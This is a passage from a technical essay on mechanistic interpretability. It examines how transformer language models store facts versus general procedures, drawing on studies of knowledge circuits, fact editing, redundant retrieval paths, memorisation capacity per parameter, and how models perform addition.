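"Scattered" is more of a problem because it bears on the condition that a circuit's inputs and outputs share a meaning. Someone who had seen only "these" and "those" would wrongly conclude that the neuron handles agreement in number. A sensible version of the condition would require testing a proposed meaning on cases that could refute it.

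### The French circuit

Niu and colleagues recommended studying the whole circuit behind an answer instead of the MLP layers alone. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, did this for facts and other associations in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and TinyLlama. The nodes of their graph are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output, and an edge connects two nodes if one can read what the other wrote. They went through the edges in order, set each to zero and calculated

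$$S(e)=\log P(o\mid s,r)-\log P_{-e}(o\mid s,r)$$

where $s$ is the subject (France), $r$ the relation (official language), $o$ the answer (French), and $P_{-e}$ the probability without the edge. If the score fell below a threshold, they deleted the edge for good and moved on to the next. They tried thresholds from 0.005 to 0.02. At 0.01, an edge survives only if removing it costs about 1% of the answer's probability.

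This is again the ablation formula, but deleting edges one after another gives different results from testing each in the full model. If either of two edges is enough to produce "French", each looks useless when tested separately. Yao and colleagues' procedure deletes the first edge. The answer then depends on the second edge, so the procedure keeps it. The resulting circuit works, but which edge it contains depends on the order of testing.

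Yao and colleagues found that the circuit for "The official language of France is" in GPT-2 Medium contains two kinds of attention head that often appear in their results. A relation head attends to "language" and promotes words related to languages. A mover head attends to "France" and brings information about it to the last position. The mover head's output already contains "French", so Yao and colleagues think it extracts the answer and doesn't just carry the name of the country. An MLP layer then combines what the heads supply, and "French" becomes the top prediction. Removing a mover head made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, while removing a relation head did the same for words like "a" and "that". These results fit a mixture of the two routes to "Beijing" that Yang and colleagues describe.

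To see how much a circuit could do alone, Yao and colleagues built one per relation and ran it with all other edges switched off. A circuit contained less than 10% of the model's edges. The scores below are the share of prompts for which the right answer was among the top ten predictions:

| Relation | Facts used to build the circuit: full model | Circuit alone | New facts: full model | Circuit alone |
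|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark's country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital city | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of 14 relations | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuits kept about three-quarters of the model's performance on the facts used to build them, while random circuits of the same size scored zero on new facts. On some relations the circuit beat the full model on new facts, which Yao and colleagues attribute to noise from the rest of the network. But the scoring method could also explain this, because a circuit that promoted the same ten common languages for every country would do well on the first row. Capitals would be a harder test because there are so many of them, but the full model got none of the new ones right, so there were no correct answers for the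 circuit to preserve.

These are circuits in the usual sense, not equivalence-class circuits. The graph has no token positions and treats each MLP layer as one node, so it can't show whether the same neurons are used each time. But some attention heads do recur across circuits. One in layer 7 belongs to the circuits for both official languages and official currencies, and one in layer 21 helps with which country a city is in, people's birthplaces and national languages. Such heads are abstract knowledge under Definition 4. If any part of the circuit is specific to France, it is probably in the MLP layers, whose neurons Yao and colleagues did not separate.

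### Editing a fact without finding it

If an experiment has located a fact, changing the network at that point should change the fact. Niu and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP layer to change the model's answer about a subject. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. In larger tests, the edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on the edited statement, but much less often on the reversed statement or one that used a synonym.

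Yao and colleagues looked at what such an edit does inside the network. In one case they used ROME to make the model answer "Intel" to a question about a controller. After the edit, a mover head that had carried "controller" to the end of the prompt carried "Intel" instead. The edited model also gave "Intel" as the creator of Windows Server. When they changed the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China and asked for his home country's official currency, the model answered "China". They suggest that edits may leave the stored fact alone and only add a strong signal that the existing circuit passes on.

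Successful edits also don't confirm where a fact is stored. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues reported that the best place to edit a fact is often not the place that tracing methods identify. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, by Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (June 2026), offers an explanation: recall takes several steps, and an edit can succeed by changing any step that the answer depends on, whether or not the fact is stored there. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence for a circuit, because it shows only that the answer passes through the edited layer, which may also be true of many other answers.

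### Several paths to "German"

Hochman and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B build up information about a person or thing as its name passes through the layers. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer was "German".

They first found the layer at which the name needs no more processing. They took the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer and copied them into every later layer at the same position. If the model still answered "German", further processing at that position was not essential to the answer. The earliest layer that passed this test was on average layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen.

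They then looked for the layers needed to get that far. They ran the model on the same sentence with Bill Gates in place of Merkel, for which the answer is "English", and saved the vectors. Then they sent the starting vectors from the Merkel sentence directly to the highest layer they could reach without losing the answer "German", and gave every skipped layer the vectors from the Gates run. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 produced "English", so layer 4 was the furthest they could go. From there, the next jump reached layer 8. The layers where the jumps landed form a path, and the model can get the answer from that path even though the layers in between contain information about Gates.

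To find an alternative path, they repeated the search, this time without requiring the path to end by the layer where the normal run had finished. They also built hybrids by joining the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps in the primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
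| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Prompts with a working hybrid path | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The step counts include the starting vectors. Prompts had an average of 2.75 working hybrids in Llama and 4.13 in Qwen. There are probably more paths than the search found, because it always took the longest possible jump and did not try every combination of layers.

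Nearly all the paths had more than two steps, which is evidence against the idea that one neuron in one layer holds a fact. The vectors at the end of a path were also often not enough to produce the answer. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only those vectors to the later layers and used Gates-style vectors everywhere else, the model no longer gave the answer for 44.5% of primary paths in Llama and 56.05% in Qwen. In those cases, other tokens also had to attend to the name at intermediate layers.

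This is consistent with the results of Dai and colleagues, who found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers. They looked only at the position of the blank, whereas Hochman and colleagues looked only at the name. A single fact can involve both positions, which is a good reason for Yang and colleagues to keep token positions separate in their graph.

The alternative paths are harder for the definition to handle. A homomorphism keeps every node at its own depth, so a path through layers 4 and 8 can't match one through layers 10 and 14. If both paths count, the model has two pieces of knowledge for Merkel's mother tongue, and more if the hybrids count too. Hochman and colleagues' paths consist of whole layers, so they don't identify the heads and neurons that an equivalence-class circuit would contain, but circuits confined to different layers can't be the same circuit.

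### Neurons and heads that cover for each other

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) found a similar redundancy among single neurons in two multilingual models. They looked for pairs of neurons where suppressing either one barely lowered the probability of the right answer but suppressing both lowered it a lot. They call these "degenerate" knowledge neurons, using the biological term for different parts that can do the same job. A neuron that isn't needed for one fact may still be needed for another, so one can't simply delete it.

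These pairs are a real example of the problem that interchangeable copying heads would cause for Definition 3. Each neuron has a negligible weight by itself, so the definition excludes both, although the answer depends on having at least one of them.

Some attention heads can also take over from others. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier research on "backup heads", which do this only when the other heads are disrupted, and on self-repair more generally, in which later parts of a network compensate for damage to earlier ones. Self-repair can hide a circuit that the model normally uses. Suppose a head produces "Beijing" on an ordinary run. If an experimenter switches it off and a later head takes over, the probability of "Beijing" hardly changes. The first head then has a negligible weight, even though it produced the answer on the ordinary run.

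To repair the weights when backups switch on only after damage, one could hold all later heads and neurons at their ordinary values while ablating the edge, so that they can't compensate. This doesn't help when two neurons are always active and either is enough on its own, so one would have to ablate them together.

### Should a definition count unused paths?

The alternative paths in Llama and Qwen appeared only under intervention. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use the deeper layers this way in ordinary runs, or whether the paths are remnants of training. The intervention also affects where the paths appear. When the researchers gave the skipped layers a copy of Merkel's earlier vectors instead of Gates's, the paths had about the same number of steps but ended roughly three to four layers later.

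The graphs in Definition 1 come from ordinary runs, so they leave out any path that a model uses only when an experimenter blocks another one. Definition 3 therefore doesn't cover such paths. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe what the model did. Similarly, someone who recites a phone number from memory hasn't looked it up, even if the number is also in their address book.

But Yang and colleagues also want to remove knowledge from a network, and unused paths matter a great deal for that purpose. An engineer who disables the primary path to "German" may find that the model still answers "German". Under Definition 6, a model lacks a piece of knowledge only if it fails to produce the output, so this model still has the knowledge even though the circuit is gone under Definition 3.

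The best solution may be to keep defining circuits by ordinary runs and accept that a piece of knowledge can have more than one circuit. One would list the circuits a model normally uses and, separately, the paths it can fall back on. The cost formula would then have to count each fact once, however many circuits it has, so something other than the circuit must determine what counts as the same fact. The obvious candidate is the relation between input and output, which Yang and colleagues thought insufficient on its own.

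### Do the same parts recur from one example to the next?

A fact like Merkel's mother tongue comes up in only a few forms. A task such as addition has many different examples, so it is a better test of whether a circuit recurs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- completing "Mary and John" sentences
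- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- answering easy school science questions
- answering harder school science questions

They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. To score a part, they measured the change in its activation between the example and an altered version with a different answer, then multiplied that change by an estimate of how strongly the answer depends on the activation.

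They made this estimate with two methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages gradients taken at several points between the two inputs. Relevance patching (RelP) changes how gradients pass back through the network so that the total credit stays the same from one layer to the next.

The circuit $S$ for a task consists of the parts that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, then

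$$\text{Reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

is the average share of an example's circuit that comes from this common stock. To measure how specific a circuit is, Li and Subramani set it to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. With $\Delta_A^B$ as the drop on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is $\Delta_A^A$ minus the average of $\Delta_A^B$ over the other five tasks. A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much damage as removing the task's own.

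| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Median reuse, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Attention heads and blocks recur but are barely specific to their task, while neurons are specific to their task but seldom recur. Both scoring methods show this contrast, and it remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of with zero.

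The two methods nevertheless selected very different parts. Their scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of their combined parts when the parts were heads and blocks, and 16% when they were neurons. By the same measure, the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The choice between Yang and colleagues' two formulas for weight could matter as much.

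### One circuit for addition?

Definition 2 requires the same head or neuron each time, so low reuse of neurons seems to count against it. But each question in the school science test is about something different, and Yang and colleagues would expect different facts to involve different neurons. Low reuse on this test is therefore weaker evidence against Definition 2 than low reuse on a task that tests a single piece of knowledge.

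Yang and colleagues describe calculating the answer to an arithmetic expression as one abstract relation, so the same circuit should recur across sums. But in Gemma 2 2B, neuron reuse on addition was only 4% under EAP-IG. If "47 + 63" and "25 + 18" use different neurons, their subgraphs don't match, and no single equivalence-class circuit covers both.

One reason not to take the 4% at face value is that each example's circuit in this experiment is huge. Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, so the top 10% is about 24,000, and 4% of that is nearly 1,000, which could include a sizeable addition circuit. The recurring neurons certainly mattered, since removing addition's own circuit reduced the model's accuracy on addition to zero. But they were not the same on every sum. Across the tasks, reuse fell to practically zero when Li and Subramani counted only neurons that appeared in at least 85% of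 examples. Even 0.1% reuse would be 24 neurons, though, so a small fixed core could still exist.

The other reason is that the scores miss any neuron that does exactly the same thing on every sum, and such neurons are the best candidates for a general procedure. For addition, the altered input is another sum. A neuron that is equally active on both sums has a change in activation of zero, so its score is zero, even if the model can't add without it. Yang and colleagues' ablation formula sets the activation to zero, so it could find these neurons. Whole blocks are less affected, because a block with thousands of neurons will almost always change in some way. This may explain some of the difference between 88.6% and 3.9%.

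Still, the drop at higher thresholds suggests that different sums use overlapping sets of neurons rather than one fixed set. Imagine three sums that use neurons A and B, B and C, and A and C. Each neuron is used in two of the sums, but none is used in all three, and no two subgraphs match. Yang and colleagues could say that each neuron has its own circuit and that the model combines several of these circuits for each sum, which the completeness assumption permits. Addition would then be many small pieces of knowledge, and calculating a sum would differ from looking it up only in degree, depending on how many sums each piece is used for.

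Another response is to use a unit other than the neuron. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse features. A second network is trained to rewrite the residual stream as a combination of these features, with only a few active at a time out of many thousands. Reuse on addition rose from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. The features were about as specific as the neurons, with an average gap of 28.3% of a task's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. So an addition procedure may recur as a pattern in the residual stream even when the neurons vary.

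This is encouraging for a definition based on recurring computation, but it isn't enough to support the definition in general, because addition was the exception. Average reuse over the six tasks rose only from 9.4% to 17.3%, and no task exceeded 8.4% when a feature had to appear in three-quarters of the examples. A larger set of features didn't help on the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried it. Features also depend on the second network, so a definition based on them would depend on two networks instead of one.

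Results for heads and blocks also give some support to a distinct mechanism for addition. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks, this time counting only parts that appeared in every example, and removed the parts that belonged to one task's circuit but not to the other's. Removing the parts exclusive to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the parts that seemed exclusive reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. These models seem to have a separate mechanism for addition, which is visible in heads and blocks, partly visible in features, and hardest to see in single neurons, the unit that Yang and colleagues chose for MLPs.

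Some variation is harmless because it comes from what the circuit works on, such as the name in the "Mary and John" sentences or the token that an induction head copies. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features recurred in at least half of the "Mary and John" sentences. Removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one sentence to the next.

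### Is shared machinery a flaw?

Li and Subramani also consider a reply to their own criticism about specificity, which is that models may learn general operations, such as finding something in the prompt and copying it, and use them for many tasks. If so, the shared parts would be real mechanisms worth studying, not a sign that the search for circuits had failed.

Yang and colleagues' definition supports this reply, because it never requires a circuit to serve only one task, and they describe mover heads as "general-purpose". A specificity gap close to zero therefore doesn't show that equivalence-class circuits are missing, but it does mean they are harder to remove cleanly, because disabling a shared head damages everything that relies on it.

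But tasks can share a part without using it in the same way. Earlier researchers found that the circuits in GPT-2 Medium for "Mary and John" sentences and for questions about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. A part may appear in both circuits only because the model needs it for every task.

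In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks. However, two tasks can use different neurons in the same block, and the neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped, except for those of the two science tests. The tasks may therefore share little within these MLP blocks beyond the blocks' location.

The other three parts were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. The other two attended to the relevant tokens whatever the task was, so they are the best candidates in this group for general machinery. Testing whether they do the same job each time would require comparing what information they carry as well as where they attend.

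## Do networks treat facts and general procedures differently?

Definition 4 sorts circuits by whether their output varies. This would be little more than a labelling scheme if facts and procedures made the same demands on a network, but Yang and colleagues believe that they don't. When they chose the shape of the Memory³ model, they informally aimed for

$$\max_{L,H,d_h,W}\ \frac{\text{capacity for abstract knowledge}}{\text{capacity for specific knowledge}}$$

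at a fixed size of 2.4 billion parameters. Here $L$ is the number of blocks, $H$ the number of heads per block, $d_h$ the size of each head and $W$ the number of neurons per MLP layer. Besides tying the capacity for abstract knowledge to $L$ and $H$, they assumed that the capacity for specific knowledge depends only on the number of parameters. Their evidence came from earlier experiments on small models.

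### How many facts fit in a parameter?

Yang and colleagues cite a limit of about 2 bits of trivia per parameter, regardless of the number of layers and heads. (One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) They credit the figure to the paper on knowledge neurons, but it comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, who trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. They chose each person's details at random, so a model could get them right only by storing them. A gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer together carry

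$$\log_2(2\times 67{,}200\times 200\times 300\times 100\times 263)\approx 47.6\ \text{bits},$$

where 67,200 is the number of possible birth dates. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits, and ignoring the names, a network the size of Memory³ could hold the details of about 100 million people.

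The figure depends heavily on the training data. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models without MLP layers. These models still stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so attention layers can store facts too, without anything like a Beijing neuron.

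Later researchers measured capacity in other ways. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences and calculated how much further the data could be compressed with the model than without it. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on problems with random answers. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could perfectly memorise a set of random facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object.

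| Source | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 appearances | 2.0 to 2.3 at best |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 appearances | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, 16-bit parameters | 3.5 on average |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, 32-bit parameters | 3.8 on average |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random answers | 0.78 |
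| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, at least 1,560 of them | 2.04 to 2.19 |

So 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the figure varies. It depends somewhat on the model's shape. Morris and colleagues measured 3.12 bits per parameter in a one-layer model with 1.33 million parameters and 3.78 in a four-layer model with 1.06 million. Basareh and colleagues kept the width fixed and found that capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers. On one of the two curves that fit their results, doubling the layers multiplies capacity by only $2^{0.65}\approx1.57$. However, the deeper models used up more of their training budget, so they might store more if trained for longer.

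### 49,920 facts and 76 neurons

The largest dataset in the study by Basareh and colleagues had 49,920 random facts about 16,640 entities. A one-layer model with one attention head, 76 neurons and hidden vectors of only 19 numbers memorised all of them. The model has 4,617 parameters, not counting its table of starting vectors.

The facts contain about 700,000 bits. Even if each of the 4,617 parameters held 32 bits, together they could store only about 148,000, so most of the information must be in the starting vectors. Definition 1, which is based on heads and neurons, treats starting vectors as nodes and gives weights only to edges, so it would not measure the main difference between two facts in this model.

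There are also more than 650 facts for every neuron, so the facts can't each have their own neuron, though different facts could still depend on different combinations of neurons. If many facts use the same combination, their circuit is abstract under Definition 4, as with capitals recalled through shared heads, even though these data contain only trivia.

### Facts don't shrink

The best evidence from released models that facts and procedures make different demands comes from how the models have changed over time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, excluding any whose answer a model could calculate. Across 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation in scores.

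Newer models did no better at recalling facts than older models of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, the recall score rose by 0.0013 per month after accounting for size, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other researchers had found that the size needed for a given score on general benchmarks halves about every 3.5 months. If factual recall had followed that trend, the score would have risen by 0.0129 per month. Li concludes that better training can compress procedures such as reasoning into fewer parameters, but that a fact that can't be derived from others, such as a founding date, takes up the same space in any model.

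Li's selection of questions makes the link with model size look stronger than it is. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which favours questions on which larger models do better. But this filter doesn't obviously explain the lack of improvement over time, which is the more important result here.

Li divides knowledge by whether a model can work out the answer from other information, not by whether the output is fixed. Li would therefore class the prime test as procedural, although it counts as specific under Definition 4. Li's division seems closer to what people mean when they contrast trivia with skill.

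### Do procedures need layers?

Yang and colleagues support the other half of their assumption by citing Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), who trained transformers on simple algorithms such as reversing a list or counting how often each letter occurs. Yang and colleagues report that several of these tasks required a minimum number of layers and heads. A transformer that met both minimums could learn the task perfectly, but accuracy dropped sharply with one fewer layer or head.

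If reversing a list requires a certain number of layers, a model with fewer can't do it, but we can't infer from that minimum how many different procedures a model with enough layers can hold. Two models with the same number of layers and heads seem unlikely to hold equally many procedures if one uses vectors of 64 numbers and the other uses vectors of 6,400.

Width also affects how easily a model learns a procedure. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers with four heads to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with totals that wrap round to zero at 113. A model with vectors of 64 numbers needed to train on 3,000 of the 12,769 possible problems to solve nearly all the others, while a model with vectors of 32 numbers needed 4,000. The narrower model could evidently carry out the procedure, but it needed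 more examples to learn it.

### Why did random facts block addition?

Yang and colleagues also rely on an experiment from the same paper, in which Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition problems with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems whose answers were random. The models then solved new addition problems only when they were about 1,570 times larger than a model trained on addition alone. Yang and colleagues write that a small model can master "addition of large numbers" (the numbers were all below 113) on clean data, but that mixing in trivial information keeps its test accuracy at zero unless the model is 1,500 times larger.

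The random answers are unlikely to have filled the smaller models' capacity. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and carries about 6.8 bits, so 6,000 answers carry about 41,000 bits. A standard transformer layer with vectors of 64 numbers has about 49,000 parameters, and a model 1,570 times larger has about 77 million. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, the larger model could store over a thousand times as much information as the random answers contain. Doubling the random answers from 3,000 to 6,000 also made little difference to the model size at which addition appeared.

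Huang and colleagues explain this through training, building on earlier work that compares two ways of fitting the data. Memorising requires larger parameters with every new example, while a general procedure needs parameters of about the same size however many examples it covers. With enough addition problems, training therefore moves from memorising to the procedure. Random subtraction has no general procedure to learn, and Huang and colleagues think that it keeps the whole model memorising until there is a great deal of spare capacity.

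Huang and colleagues tested this by giving addition and subtraction separate parameters, and smaller models were then able to learn addition. This supports Yang and colleagues' plan to keep trivia out of the network. But the random subtraction problems used the same numbers as the addition problems, so the two tasks may have interfered with each other more than arithmetic and capital cities would, for example. Huang and colleagues also inferred which kind of circuit a model had from its accuracy on new problems, without examining the circuit itself. Yang and colleagues' definition was meant to avoid this kind of inference.

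### Working out 36 + 59

Arithmetic is Yang and colleagues' first example of an abstract relation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They approximated the model with a more readable network built from sparse features, and followed which features led to the answer "95" for the prompt "36 + 59 =".

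The model used two routes at once to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other used only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" raised the scores of answers ending in 5. Together, the routes gave 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its response described carrying the one, as taught in school.

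The estimate only has to fall within 5 of the true answer. If the first route had produced 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also what a person gets by adding in columns and forgetting to carry the one. A model that never carries can therefore make some of the same mistakes, so the carrying mistakes that Bie and colleagues counted in commercial models are weaker evidence of column-by-column addition than they appear.

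Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in open models, including Llama 3 8B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Many of the neurons that mattered responded to a simple pattern, such as an operand or a result within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. Their combined effect usually favoured the right answer, though no single neuron determined it. Switching off the neurons whose patterns fitted a particular sum reduced accuracy on that sum more than switching off other important neurons did. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise whole sums.

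### Is a last-digit neuron specific?

Suppose one neuron responds when a sum is between 90 and 99, and raises the scores of all ten numbers. Its output varies, so its circuit is abstract under Definition 4. A neuron that responds only when the sum is exactly 95 has a fixed output and a clear shared meaning, so its circuit is specific. The two neurons differ only in how wide a range they cover.

A neuron that responds to last digits 6 and 9 can have a specific or an abstract circuit, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If "95" is a single token, the neuron contributes to "15", "25", "95" and many other outputs, and its circuit is abstract. If each digit is a separate token, the output can be "5" every time, and the circuit is specific. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the GPT-2 tokenizer may keep a year such as 1991 as one token, while the LLaMA tokenizer splits it into four.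 It seems wrong for this choice to determine whether a model's knowledge of 6 + 9 counts as a fact or a general procedure.

Narrow pieces like these can still add up to a fairly general ability. A table of whole answers for adding two-digit numbers would need 8,100 entries, one for each ordered pair. The last digits have only 100 combinations, and the sums run from 20 to 198, so 18 bands of ten cover all the possible sizes. A model with these 118 narrow detectors could in principle identify the answer to all 8,100 problems, including ones it had never seen, if it could estimate sizes well enough to choose the right band.

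This scheme also helps explain why Li and Subramani found low reuse of neurons for addition in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* The sums 36 + 59 and 46 + 59 would use the same detector for the last digit but different detectors for size. Sums would share neurons with one another in many ways, without all sharing the same ones.

The method stops being general as the numbers get longer. Three-digit numbers have sums from 200 to 1,998, so covering them takes 180 bands of ten, and each extra digit multiplies the number of bands by about ten. The schoolbook method avoids this growth by reusing the same small table in every column.

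### What happens with longer numbers?

Alan Sun tested how far one model's addition extends in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. He divided addition into 64 tasks according to the length of the two numbers, from one to eight digits each, and gave Gemma 2 2B three worked examples before every problem. The table shows the model's accuracy on some of these tasks, with 1,000 problems per task:

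| Digits in the first number | Digits in the second number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 47% |
| 6 | 2 | 70% |
| 6 | 6 | 67% |
| 6 | 7 | 22% |
| 7 | 7 | 48% |
| 7 | 8 | 7% |
| 8 | 8 | 22% |

A column-by-column procedure with occasional errors wouldn't produce these results. If each column had an independent 5% chance of error, the model would still get 66% of eight-digit sums right. The order of the numbers shouldn't matter, but accuracy was 23 points higher when the six-digit number came first. The model was also much worse at adding a seven-digit number to a six-digit one than at adding two seven-digit numbers, which suggests that it had trouble lining up columns when the lengths differed.

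To compare the circuits, Sun then measured how much each of the model's roughly 79,000 connections between components affected performance on each task, and ranked the connections by importance. He linked two tasks if the correlation between their rankings reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 tasks formed a single group. At 0.6, they formed about five groups, based mostly on which number was longer and by how much. As the threshold approached 1, each task formed its own group.

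Depending on the threshold, then, the same model has one, five or 64 circuits for addition. The single group at 0.4 suggests that all the tasks rely on some common components, as earlier studies of arithmetic also found. The differences at higher thresholds are somewhat informative too, because tasks that differed only in whether the longer number came first often fell into different groups and had different accuracies. Sun interprets this as a sign that the model hasn't fully learned that $a+b=b+a$. The evidence is a correlation, though, and he says only that it suggests a possible causal link. His graph, like Yao and colleagues', doesn't separate the neurons within an MLP layer.

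A change of circuit is sometimes correct. Sun also tested Phi-1.5 on logical expressions. Putting brackets around parts of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer, yet the model used measurably different circuits with and without brackets, and adding them cut its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. For example, "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. The model again used different circuits, as it should here, and its performance was much steadier. Whether two circuits should match therefore depends on the task, which Yang and colleagues' matching rule can't account for because it uses only the graph.

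### Removing what the model memorised

If facts and procedures occupy different parts of a network, researchers should be able to remove one and keep the other. Merullo and colleagues tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), using directions in a model's weights. Moving the weights along a direction changes many parameters together, and the direction's curvature measures how steeply the model's prediction error rises as they move.

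Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts, which separates widely used directions from rarely used ones. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of a million texts, and another has a curvature of 1,000 on a single memorised passage and 0 on everything else. The second matters far more to its passage, but its average is 0.001, compared with 1 for the first. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore damage recall of memorised passages most.

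After the edit, the models did recite much less memorised text, and they kept most of their logical reasoning ability. They could still answer factual questions when the relevant passage was in the prompt. They got worse at recalling facts without a passage, as Yang and colleagues would predict, but they also got worse at arithmetic.

This result groups arithmetic with facts, which fits the picture of addition as many narrow detectors, each useful for only some sums. Part of the loss may have a simpler explanation, since arithmetic requires an exact answer and may be more easily disrupted by any change to the weights. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that trivia is in one part of the network and arithmetic is with reasoning in another.

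Reciting a passage word for word takes very specific knowledge, since only one output is correct. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), Lasy, Knees and Woltran looked for the circuits behind it by comparing texts that a model continued from memory with similar texts where it departed from the original. Some circuits could both start a recitation and keep it going, while others could only keep it going. The mechanisms that stopped a recitation worked across different kinds of text, but those that started one depended more on the context. So even word-for-word recall seems to combine parts tied to particular material with parts used for many passages.

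### Between a list and a rule

In many sets of facts, some can be derived from others but the rest must be memorised. If Ann is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Ann's, so a model needs to store only one of the two facts. Basareh and colleagues built datasets with symmetric relations like this one, and others in which one-third of the facts each followed from two others, as a grandparent relation follows from two parent relations. With 360 or more facts, models could memorise both kinds of dataset using narrower vectors than they needed for random facts. But this advantage appeared only after a thorough search for good training settings. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the models needed the same width for structured facts as for random ones.

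Training can also leave a model partway between memorising answers and using a general procedure. Huang and colleagues trained models with the number of addition problems set near the point where the two methods are about equally efficient, and the models reached moderate accuracy on new problems. They attribute this to a mixture of both kinds of circuit in one model. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then stored less about each passage as they learned patterns that many passages share.

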